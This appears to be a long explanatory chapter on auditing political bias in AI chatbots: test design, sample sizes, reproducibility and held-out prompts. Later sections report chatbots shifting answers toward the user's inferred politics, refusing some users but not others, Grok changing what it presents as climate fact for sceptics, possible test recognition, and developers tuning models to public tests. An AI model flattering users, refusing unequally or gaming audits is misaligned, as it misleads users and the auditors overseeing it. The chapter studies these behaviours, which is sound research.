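Models change at least as fast. On the Political Compass, where each axis runs from −10 to +10, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi placed GPT-4 almost at the centre, at −0.6 on economics and −0.5 on social questions. The later GPT-5 mini scored −6.2 and −6.3, far to the liberal left. The quiz's fixed zero makes such drift easy to see, but Stray and colleagues observe that nobody has argued that this zero is neutral.

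When the baseline comes from opinion polls, a model's score can change while the model stays the same. If public support for a carbon tax fell from 62% to 50%, a chatbot that still answered yes 60 times in 100 would go from 2 points too unfavourable to 10 points too favourable. An audit result therefore needs a date for the baseline as well as for the model.

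## Building a set of test prompts that others can rerun

After choosing a baseline, an auditor needs questions to put to the model. Many early researchers took their questions from political questionnaires written for people, most often the Political Compass Test, the online quiz introduced in the previous section. Respondents rate each statement, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

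### Why questionnaire results were unstable

Chatbots often decline to pick an answer on the Political Compass Test, so researchers have used prompts meant to force a choice. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found such prompts in 10 of the 12 papers they reviewed that had given the test to language models. When they gave it to ten models without forcing a choice, three of the four GPT models never picked an option and the fourth did so once. Even the most compliant model failed to choose on about a quarter of the statements. Of 100 sampled answers that picked no option, 63 gave arguments for both sides. The test cannot score such answers, though many auditors would call them neutral.

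The result also depended on how the researchers forced the choice. Some prompts added a threat, such as "or I will lose my job". The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions to choose but mostly stopped giving valid answers when the prompt included a threat.

Small changes of wording also affected the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on economics and −1.9 on social questions when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's own 2020 chart. When asked for a text such as a blog post instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements.

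These models are obsolete, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found similar problems in eight newer ones. They gave each model the quiz in 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, so the direction of the early findings held up better than the exact scores. But changing only the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

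They also reconstructed the quiz's secret scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Under this formula, a model that always chose the first option, whatever the statement, would score +4.36 on the social axis, which is clearly authoritarian. A model that answered at random would score in the centre on average. The smallest model did score there, and its answers showed no consistent direction. A score near zero, like GPT-4's in the previous section, is therefore not enough to show that a model is moderate.

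The quiz still has defenders. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a consistent and tractable basis for large comparisons, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. Maxim Lott, who runs the website Tracking AI, gives the quiz to chatbots every day and likes that its questions haven't changed for decades, which is useful for tracking trends. However, if a chatbot refuses a question ten times, Lott marks the refusal but scores the last answer it gave, so a chatbot that stopped taking sides would keep its old position on the chart.

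### Topics, tasks, wording and weights

The alternative is to give models the kinds of requests that users make. To build *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They removed messages that were not in English or were plainly irrelevant, such as requests for code, and used GPT-4 to pick out the 32,100 that concerned politics. They then used software to group similar messages, discarded spam and other unusable groups, and took one issue from each of the remaining 212.

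The tasks came from the same messages. Four graduate students went through 8,700 political writing requests and replaced each topic with a blank. They kept the users' spelling, including errors such as "poeem". The result was 3,916 different templates, including requests for essays, stories and rap lyrics.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted this method to the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 issues from three popular online questionnaires that match voters to parties and added 10 of their own. They picked 77 IssueBench templates suited to political writing tasks, such as policy briefs, speeches and letters to the editor, and translated them into Swedish.

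Both ways of finding topics can miss issues. Users' messages show what people ask about, but may not include an issue that becomes important during a campaign. Voter questionnaires cover the campaign, but only the issues their editors choose. The Swedish tasks are also less realistic than they look, because they come from English-speaking users and the researchers used their own judgement to select them. Nobody knows how often Swedish voters ask for each one.

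Both teams worded every issue in three ways. The neutral version names the issue, and the positive and negative versions add that it is a good or bad idea, respectively. Answers to the neutral version reveal the model's default stance, and answers to the other two show whether it follows instructions equally well for both sides. In the Swedish study, 107 issues × 77 tasks × 3 wordings gave 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 for six models.

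Neutral prompts are hard to write. IssueBench uses phrases such as "the legalization of marijuana", which don't suggest an answer. The Swedish prompts use whole proposals, and the researchers' example of a neutral prompt requests an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", so it asks for only one side of the argument.

The weight given to each issue can also change the result. Bruinsma and colleagues weighted all 97 issues equally when they compared models with parties, and 13 of those issues concerned migration. If a model tilted 10 points to the right on migration and 2 points to the left on everything else, equal weights would put its average 0.4 points to the left. If the auditor gave migration 30% of the weight because voters cared about it that much, the average would be 1.6 points to the right. Equal weighting also counts some questions twice, since two of the Swedish proposals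 are about language requirements for citizenship. Fixing the weights before the test and reporting each topic separately is safer.

### What the Swedish study found

The researchers sent each prompt once to each model between July 30 and August 12, 2026. A grader model, a language model that scores another model's answers, then sorted the texts into six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or mixed, mostly against, only against, and refusal. The first five count as +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, and the average excludes refusals. On a proposal to introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral or mixed, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and refused three times. Its average score was (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74, or −0.46.

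The table shows how the models answered the neutral prompts. The last column gives each model's average correlation with the other five, where 1 would mean that it ranked the issues in the same order as they did.

| Model | Issues where at least half the texts were neutral | Issues where at least half were only in favour | Correlation with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 0.77 |
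| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0.63 |

"In favour" here means in favour of the proposal as worded, which could be left-wing or right-wing. No model wrote mostly against a neutrally worded proposal on any issue. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed. This suggests that the models largely agreed with whatever the prompt proposed. An auditor could check for this by including the reverse of every proposal.

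Grok scored −0.46 on the third gender and +1.92 on the repeal, both on the conservative side, so agreement with the prompt can't explain its results. It also scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03. When told to take a particular side, all six models usually did, arguing in favour in 83% to 93% of texts and against in 97% to 99%.

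All six models were closest on average to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. On this measure, a model that was neutral on everything would also be 1 point from a party that "agrees" or "disagrees" and 2 points from a party that does so "completely", so it would seem closest to the party with the mildest answers. The ranking of parties is therefore weak evidence of the models' politics.

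The Chalmers University of Technology press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the study's result as reassuring. That is fair for GPT, which mostly wrote balanced texts, but less clearly so for DeepSeek, whose average could be moderate because one-sided texts on different issues cancelled out. The study also tested single requests with no conversation history, which may matter if answers depend on who seems to be asking. The researchers had not yet finished checking the grader against human coders.

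IssueBench found more partisanship in its ten models, most of them from 2024. Every model had a consistent stance on at least 70% of the 212 issues. On 17 of 20 issues with US voter data, the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters, though that data came from volunteers on a website. Newer models, Swedish politics and the choice of issues could each account for part of the difference.

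### Changing only a name

Many things can vary in a realistic writing task, so it can be hard to tell what caused a difference. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, gave up some realism for control. They wrote sentences with a blank for a name, filled in different names, and asked models to classify the results. One sentence states that a country's funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification. The right label is "not credible" whichever country is named, so a model whose label changes with the name is relying on the name.

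For each sentence, the score measures how far a model's rating of a country is from its average rating of all countries. Suppose "credible" counts as +1 and "not credible" as −1, and the model assigns them probabilities of 20% and 80% for one country. The raw score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the average for all countries on that sentence is −0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1, this country scores +2 because it is two standard deviations above average. The researchers then average these scores over about 1,000 sentences per task.

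The study tested 16 models that anyone can download, using 984 politicians as well as countries and companies, and collected 1.9 billion data points. Politicians from the left and centre had an average score of +0.040, and those from the right and far right −0.052. Jacinda Ardern had the highest score of any politician (+0.55) and Donald Trump the lowest (−0.87). However, far-right politicians did slightly better than others on a task about leadership.

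Because GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences, the researchers checked whether real text would give the same result by comparing the sentences' scores with scores from news articles, tweets and other sources. For the basic version of Llama 3 70B, the correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the sentences work for classification, though the team had also used GPT-5.1 to edit some of the real texts. The comparison doesn't show that a model which mislabels a sentence about Trump would write him a worse speech.

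The audit also covered three languages, and the average size of the bias was 0.203 in English, 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian. Its direction was much the same in all three. An English-only audit would have overstated the problem for Russian speakers. Native speakers checked the translations, but political terms can have different connotations in each language, so some of the gap may come from the translation.

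Even a test that only swaps names needs a control, or an auditor could mistake ordinary inconsistency in a model's answers for bias. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) had seven models analyse invented conflicts, then exchanged the aggressor and the victim. A grader scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15. The test compared rival countries, such as Russia and Ukraine, with fictional countries and pairs without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany. For every model, the difference was larger for the rivals than for the comparison pairs, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. Rewording the opening sentence also produced sizeable differences, and swapping the countries added 1.24 points to them.

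### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose each answer favours one of two sides, and a balanced model would favour each half the time. An auditor wants to detect a model that splits 54 to 46. The number of independent answers required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.04² = 1,225.

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly finding a balanced model biased to 5%. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the tilt if it exists, called 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a single answer when the odds are even, and 0.04 is the size of the tilt. Because the tilt is squared, detecting a split of 52 to 48 would take four times as many answers, or 4,900.

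Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they aren't independent. If an auditor collects m answers to each of N prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, five answers to each of 100 prompts are equivalent to 500 / 3, or about 167, independent answers. With a sample of that size, an auditor can reliably detect only a tilt of about 61 to 39 or larger. Asking each prompt more often barely helps, since even a million answers per prompt would be equivalent to no more than 200 independent ones. To reach the equivalent of 1,225 independent answers, the auditor needs either 1,225 prompts with one answer each or 735 prompts with five each (3,675 answers in total).

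Röttger and colleagues found the same thing in practice. One answer per IssueBench prompt gave nearly the same results as five, and 250 templates per issue gave nearly the same results as 1,000. They recommend the smaller design, which needs about a twentieth as many answers. The 77 templates in the Swedish study are few by that standard. If they were a random sample, the margin of error for one model on one issue would be up to 11 percentage points, compared with 6 for 250 templates.

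Answers on the same topic can also be correlated. If 1,225 prompts cover only 20 topics, and answers within a topic have a correlation of 0.1, the answers support a claim about politics in general only as well as about 174 independent answers would. The name-swapping audit reuses about 1,000 sentences per task, so its 1.9 billion data points give less certainty than the same number of independent ones would.

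Abboud and colleagues dealt with this problem by resampling. They drew at random from their 61 conflict scenarios, allowing repeats, and recalculated each model's score. They did this 10,000 times and used the spread of the results as the margin of error. This method keeps all the answers to a scenario together, so it doesn't treat them as separate evidence.

Testing many issues also raises the risk of false alarms. An auditor who tests 107 issues separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, should expect about five from a perfectly balanced model. Bruinsma and colleagues compared eight parties in 28 pairs for each model and used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. This is why they don't claim that any model favours the Social Democrats.

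### What to publish so that others can rerun the test

| What the auditor publishes | Why a second team needs it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, exactly as sent | Changing one verb moved GPT-3.5's score by several points. |
| The model's exact version | A name such as "GPT Chat Latest" can refer to a different model next month. |
| The dates of the test | The team can check whether an update or a major news event came in between. |
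| Settings, such as randomness and maximum length | A low length limit can cut off an answer before it reaches the other side's arguments. |
| The system prompt, or a statement that there was none | A standing instruction to be balanced could account for the result. |
| All raw answers, including blanks and refusals | The team can grade them again without querying the model. |
| The grading instructions and the grader's version | A different grader may draw the line between "mostly" and "only" elsewhere. |
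| The code | Choices about exclusions and averages are often visible only there. |

Researchers have often left these details out. In their review of 12 Political Compass papers, Röttger and colleagues found that eight did not report the settings used to generate answers.

The Swedish study shows why raw records matter. Its software logged 1,952 blank answers as successful, and the team noticed them only in a later check. Of these, 1,720 came from DeepSeek. It lost 7% of its answers, nearly all because it reached the length limit. The team excluded the blanks and reported the number for each model. If the blanks had clustered on certain issues and nobody had kept a record, DeepSeek's results could have been wrong and no outsider could have detected it.

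Even full publication doesn't guarantee that a second team will get identical texts. Models normally choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable option. Answers from commercial services can still vary slightly at 0, because rounding in their calculations depends on how the server groups requests. Debevc and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 removes variation between repeated answers but makes the result more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. An auditor who repeats one prompt at this setting may get the same answer every time and miss that a synonym in the prompt would reverse it.

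A bigger obstacle is that a company can change the model behind a name without telling anyone, or withdraw it. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded the version that each service reported, which helps to date the result but doesn't preserve the model. Abboud and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only models with downloadable weights, which anyone can store and run again. Auditors of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini don't have that option.

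A second team should expect a similar result, even though the model's answers will be worded differently. If two teams each collect 1,225 independent answers from an unchanged model, their percentages can easily differ by up to 4 points by chance. A rerun that finds 51% does not refute an audit that found 54%, though it weakens the case that the model tilts at all. If the rerun finds 44%, either the model has changed or one of the teams has made a mistake, and the raw answers are the best place to start looking for the cause.

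### Public prompts and held-out prompts

IssueBench and the name-swapping audit have published their prompts or templates, and the Political Compass has been online since 2001. This lets critics check the questions themselves for slant. For example, anyone can object to the Swedish prompt about the euro because the researchers printed it.

Developers can also train on public prompts, either by accident, because training data includes much of the public web, or on purpose, to get a better score. A model could then give balanced answers to the test prompts but slanted answers to other questions. The prompt sets that OpenAI and Anthropic use to evaluate their own models raise the same concern, since a company that writes a test can also tune its model to it.

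Held-out prompts, which the auditor keeps secret until after the test, make this kind of tuning much harder. But the public then has to trust that the questions are fair, and a company with a bad result can reasonably complain that it can't examine them. An auditor who tests a commercial model also has to send the prompts to the company's servers, where the company may be able to store them, so a held-out set is most reliable the first time it is used.

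An auditor can resolve much of the distrust of a test by publishing the prompts afterward. The auditor can also prove that nobody altered them once the results were in by publishing a cryptographic hash before the test. The hash is a short code computed from the file of prompts. Changing even one letter of the file would produce a different code, so anyone can later confirm that the published file is the original. Critics can then judge the same questions that the model answered, though the hash doesn't show that those questions were fair. After publishing the prompts, the auditor needs new ones for the next round.

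An auditor might replace a third of the prompts each year and publish the retired ones. Scores may then change because the new prompts are harder, even if the model is the same. The auditor could measure this effect by running the old and new prompts on one model at the same time. Keeping some public prompts permanently also helps to track trends, as long as nobody treats a good score on them as proof of balance.

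A third compromise is to publish the method and keep only the selection of prompts secret. The 212 issues and 3,916 templates in IssueBench make about 830,000 neutral prompts, and an auditor could draw 1,225 of them at random. Critics could inspect the whole pool in advance, but a developer would not know which prompts to expect. The developer could still train on the entire pool, but that would be less of a problem than training on a short test, because a model that gives balanced answers to 830,000 varied requests has probably improved for many users. This method would not cover an issue missing from the pool, such as a scandal that breaks two weeks before the vote.

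For an audit with legal or commercial consequences, the best option is probably to draw prompts secretly from a public pool, add new held-out prompts on current issues, and publish them all afterwards. The auditor can then compare the model's results on the two groups. If a model splits 50 to 50 on 1,225 prompts from the public pool and 58 to 42 on 1,225 new ones, the gap is twice what chance would normally produce. The developer may have tuned the model to the pool, or the model may lean more on the new issues. To separate these explanations, the auditor could write new prompts on the old issues and see whether the tilt remains.

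## How answers change with who seems to be asking

Most of the tests described so far gave a model a question but no information about the person asking it. Real users mention a job or a church, or write "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants", and some chatbots store details from earlier conversations. From this, a model can infer what kind of person is asking. Models are also prone to sycophancy, which means shifting their answers towards what the user seems to want, partly because the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer agreement. If this happens with political questions, an audit's result depends on who the auditor appears to be.

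### One sentence about the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether answers change with who seems to be asking by adding one sentence to the prompt. They used the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys, for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. In April 2026 they asked six models all the questions without any information about the asker. They then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, under six conditions that differed only in who was asking. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses in total.

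In the main conditions, the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same words with "progressive Democrat" instead. The table shows how often, across the 500 survey questions, each model's answer was closer to the Democrats' answers than to the Republicans'.

| Stated asker | Closer to Democrats (range over six models) |
|---|---|
| None (the default) | 70–77% |
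| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the prompt did not say who was asking, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. When the stated asker was a conservative Republican, the share of Democrat-leaning answers fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model was closer to Republicans on most questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed most, with 14% to 15% of their answers leaning Democrat. On the Political Compass, five of the six models crossed from left to right, and GPT-4o moved right but stayed on the left.

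### What "closer" means

The researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement along the answer scale needed to turn one set of answers into another. When a model gives a single answer, the distance is the average number of steps between that answer and people's answers. Dividing by the longest possible distance puts the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose that 50% of Democrats strongly support a rent cap, 30% support it, 15% oppose it and 5% strongly oppose it. Among Republicans the figures are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If a model answers "support", 65% of Democrats are one step away and 5% are two steps away, so the average distance is 0.75 steps. Dividing by the longest possible distance, three steps, gives 0.25.

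| Model's answer | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Support | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Oppose | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Strongly oppose | 0.75 | 0.33 |

A single step from "support" to "oppose" puts the model closer to Republicans, but a step from "support" to "strongly support" leaves its distance from Democrats unchanged, even though it has moved left. This affects the study's headline comparison, in which models moved 8.0 times as far towards the conservative asker (0.081) as towards the progressive one (0.010). Törnberg and Schimmel measured the first shift as closeness gained to Republicans and the second as closeness gained to Democrats, so a model already near the Democrats could move further left without the measure recording it. The rightward shift is clearly larger, but the eightfold ratio depends on the measure. In plain shares,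 the shift is 28 to 62 points towards the conservative asker and 10 to 17 points towards the progressive one.

### Why the shift is lopsided

Törnberg and Schimmel think that the default prompt already suggests a left-leaning asker, so a progressive label adds little. To check, they took the 30 most partisan questions and asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models named the Democrat-coded answer 75% of the time when the prompt didn't identify the asker, 87% when it identified a progressive and 19% when it identified a conservative. When asked to describe the default asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of replies.

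This evidence is suggestive, but the models placed this researcher at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the centre. A model may also name an answer as the one the asker wants only because it rates that answer best. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

A ceiling effect is a simpler explanation. A model that sides with Democrats on 75% of questions can rise by only 25 points but can fall by 75. The researchers point out that the further left a model was by default, the further right it moved for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and the less it moved left for the progressive one (−0.79). This counts against the idea that left-leaning models resist conservative cues. But the researchers acknowledge that a ceiling effect would produce the same pattern, so the correlations don't show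 that the models were flattering an imagined academic. If every model ended at 30% for a conservative asker, one that started at 77% would fall 47 points and one that started at 70% would fall 40, whatever asker each had first inferred.

Another possibility is that models treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer in that role. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. The best evidence that it doesn't explain all of it comes from two milder conditions, which presented the asker as a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress. Neither sentence contains a request to play a role, yet the same lopsided pattern appeared, though it was smaller.

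The default lean is a real result, whatever its cause. The researchers also presented the asker as a student doing civics homework, a retiree with a postal survey and an "ordinary American". Compared with the default, the average distance from Democrats changed by −0.008, +0.032 and +0.035 respectively, while presenting the asker as a conservative Republican changed it by +0.47 on the same questions. If the lean were mostly a response to seemingly academic askers, the retiree should have received noticeably different answers. The Political Compass result also supports this. By the researchers' count, 36 of the test's statements are right-wing and 20 are left-wing, so a model that agreed with everything would score slightly to the right, but all six models scored left.

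### Clues weaker than a party label

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compared how several kinds of clues about the user affected ten models' answers on topics from the United States, Britain and Australia. When a short biography called the user liberal or conservative, the two sets of answers differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, so the effect persists in recent models. The difference was larger, at 0.83 to 1.48 points, in models that anyone can download. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

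Vocabulary changed the models' answers even when the prompt contained no biography. Replacing one side's terms with the other's, as with the two phrases for migrants above, reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for the downloadable models and 4.2% for the three commercial ones. Some of these reversals may be responses to the wording itself rather than guesses about the user, since a loaded term slightly changes the question.

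An auditor who tests only one kind of clue about a user's politics can also rank models wrongly. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models either a description of the user's political group or an opinion with no group attached, and scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Llama 3.3 70B's replies to left-wing and right-wing users differed by 4.6 points when it was given the group and by 10.3 when it was given the opinion. Kimi K2.5's replies differed by 15.8 points when it was given the group, but when users stated an opinion, its replies shifted 5.2 points away from their views. Across the 13 models, those that shifted more toward the user's group tended to shift less toward the user's opinion (correlation −0.76).

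Shifts in the answers were also harder to see when the prompt described the user's group but gave no opinion on the issue. Grader models flagged 20% of these replies for leaving out one side's facts, compared with 28% when the prompt contained an opinion and 9% of ordinary replies.

*AI Pandering* describes an audit in which language models played users with various political outlooks and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but clues to it built up as they talked, and the chatbots moved towards the users' initial views in 60% to 90% of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users.

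### Who gets an answer at all

A chatbot can treat users unequally by answering some and refusing others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which a scripted user gradually revealed a view, asked a question about the topic and pressed twice for a direct reply. The study counted any reply that took no position as a refusal and scored the remaining answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

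GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position, and its average score ranged from 8.40 for strongly liberal users to 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 refused all 900 times. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5% or less of its answers to any other group. Grok 4.3 also refused most of the time. When it did answer, its scores averaged 0.07 for strong conservatives and about 4 for strong liberals, which is still slightly on the restrictive side.

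An auditor who scored each refusal as a neutral 5 would place several of these systems near the centre and miss the differences between them. This scoring would also hide changes over time. Under it, Grok's average fell only slightly, from 5.10 in version 3 to 4.72 in version 4.3, but Grok 3 adapted to users on both sides, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives.

As a control, Timoneda included a harmless question about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six systems shifted their answers towards the user's taste, including those that refused to discuss abortion. Since those systems can adapt to the user, their restraint on politics must come from their developers' rules or training.

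### How far twelve personas can push a model

A user's clues are weak compared with a direct instruction. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested how far instructions can move a model. The researchers wrote twelve political personas, from moderate to hardline, and put them in the system prompts of seven models. The personas used phrases such as "You believe", so they gave the model an identity rather than describing the user. Each model answered 70 quiz questions ten times under each persona and ten times with none, for 63,700 answers in all.

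The persona explained about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. The personas' share was partly bound to be high because the researchers chose personas that span the political spectrum. That choice doesn't explain the models' low share, since a model that kept its own position would have stood out. Models' scores moved by 24 to 33 points on average, on scales from 0 to 100. Prompt length can't explain these shifts, because a politically neutral persona as long as the hardline ones moved DeepSeek's scores by only 4 points.

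The study also helps to explain the lopsided shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found. On average, the hardline right-wing economic persona moved models 52 points from their starting positions, and the radical left-wing one moved them 38. Most models had started on the left, so they had less far to go to reach the left-wing target. They also finished nearer to that target (about 8 points away) than to the right-wing one (about 11), so the larger shift to the right doesn't mean they matched the right-wing persona more closely. An audit that compares shifts should therefore report where the models ended up as well as how far they moved.

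These figures show how widely the writer of a system prompt can vary a model's answers. They don't predict how the model will answer a conservative who asks about taxes. But Bućan and colleagues observe that software can now assemble such a profile from a user's past conversations, in which case nobody deliberately chose the political position it contains.

### One question, four times, in real accounts

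These researchers all invented the people asking the questions, but the Algorithms+Elections Project worked with 160 real ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine between October 31 and November 3, 2026. A browser extension sent each question through the participant's own account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for.

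Asking four times, twice with memory and twice without, helps separate the effect of memory from chance, since one answer with memory and one without would probably differ even if memory did nothing. Suppose the judges score answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), and give a user's answers −2 and −1 with memory and 0 and +1 without. Comparing each answer with memory to each one without gives gaps of 2, 3, 1 and 2 points, an average of 2. But the two answers with memory also differ from each other by 1 point, as do the two without. Subtracting this ordinary variation leaves 1 point as the effect of memory.

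The effect calculated this way across all participants was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This measures the size of the difference but not its direction. In a second calculation, which accounted for each participant's party, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own side. On that estimate, a Democrat and a Republican who asked the same question would get answers less than 0.2 points further apart because of memory. The evidence for the first result is stronger, because chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 0.1% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the second.

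One Michigan Democrat, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer scored 0 without memory. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The Algorithms+Elections Project picked this case as an illustration, and it is far from typical. Only two of the 576 voting-advice answers contained endorsements. Both came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory makes endorsements more likely. The project also found that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

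In the laboratory, one sentence reversed most of GPT-5's answers to partisan survey questions, while in the field, months of stored conversation barely changed ChatGPT's answers. The field participants' questions included no party label, and ChatGPT could write a full answer where the survey forced a choice. The preliminary field result is the better guide to what memory did in ordinary accounts that week. It probably understates personalisation as a whole, because the researchers worded the questions, which removed the clues in each user's own vocabulary. ChatGPT can also often access a user's name and approximate location with memory off, so the comparison answers were not fully anonymous.

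### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently when its prompt looks like a test, regardless of what it infers about the asker's politics. It might answer a questionnaire cautiously but argue one side when a user asks for help with a letter. An audit built from recognisable test questions would miss this bias.

Audit questions are often easy to recognise. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the default asker, 91% of the descriptions cited the multiple-choice format. Adding a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI changed the share of Democrat-leaning answers by at most 5 points, with no consistent direction. This is only partly reassuring, because the study compared an announced test with a prompt that the models already identified as a survey, and neither resembles everyday use.

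A better check would put the same issue to a model in two forms, one that looks like a test and one copied from ordinary conversations. But the format alone can change answers, so a difference would not prove that the model had detected a test. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that loaded terms usually had more effect in multiple-choice questions, and loaded premises in free text. An auditor could learn more by keeping the format fixed and varying only the signs of a test, such as question numbers or the phrase "for research purposes".

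### Reporting a profile across askers

If answers depend on the asker, an audit should report results for several kinds of asker, because a single score describes at most one of them. An example with three invented chatbots illustrates how an average can hide differences between askers. The scores run from −2 (against a rent cap) to +2 (in favour).

| Chatbot | Asker who supports the cap | Asker who gives no clue | Asker who opposes the cap | Average score |
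|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | Refuses | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

Chatbot A treats everyone alike, B tells people what they already think, and C offers its views only to opponents of the cap. Timoneda recommends reporting four things for each topic: the share of users who get an answer, how that share varies with users' politics, how the position taken varies with their politics, and what the refusals convey, since a refusal can still frame the issue in one side's favour.

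Such a profile takes more data. As calculated in the previous section, an auditor needs 1,225 independent answers to detect a model that splits 54 to 46 instead of evenly. To detect a 4-point gap between two askers, the auditor needs about 2,450 answers for each, because both figures are uncertain. Using the same prompts for both askers reduces this number. If the paired answers have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 1,225 for each asker.

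The auditor also has to choose which kinds of user to simulate. Declared partisans produce the largest shifts in answers but are rare, whereas users with long chat histories are common but hard to simulate. A sensible minimum would be to test prompts that give no clue to the user's views, prompts that state a view from each side, and prompts that use each side's vocabulary without stating a view. Field data can then show how often each kind of user occurs. Without such data, an auditor who averages the results has to guess how much weight to give each kind.

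### Whether adapting is a fault or a service

People often want a chatbot to adapt to them. A landlord asking about a rent cap has more use for the rules on repairs than for advice on finding a flat, and a campaign volunteer wants a speech for one side. Bućan and colleagues note that a model that can express many outlooks may serve a divided public better than one that gives everybody its developer's outlook. In *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) describe field experiments in which readers were more satisfied with a news app when they could change how it presented an event. A significant share wanted news aligned with their politics, but most wanted less opinion and more fact. A model that slants the news to match readers' inferred politics would therefore often fail to give them what they want.

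Unlike the readers in that experiment, who chose their settings, users have no such choice when a chatbot infers their politics, and they never see the answers other people get. Columbia Journalism Review reports interviews with twenty people who all preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought it less biased. It also cites the Princeton researchers Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, who warn of a feedback loop in which users grow ever more confident. Users who mistake a chatbot's repetition of their own views for an independent opinion have a reason to feel surer that they are right.

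Changing which facts come first is the easiest kind of adaptation to defend, and changing what the model presents as true is the hardest. Grok did the latter in Timoneda's climate conversations. It scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. It said outright that warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated in 22% or 31% of its answers, depending on how sceptical the user was. Most of the other systems gave sceptics and believers nearly identical answers, so a chatbot can adapt to users on matters of taste without changing what it tells them about science.

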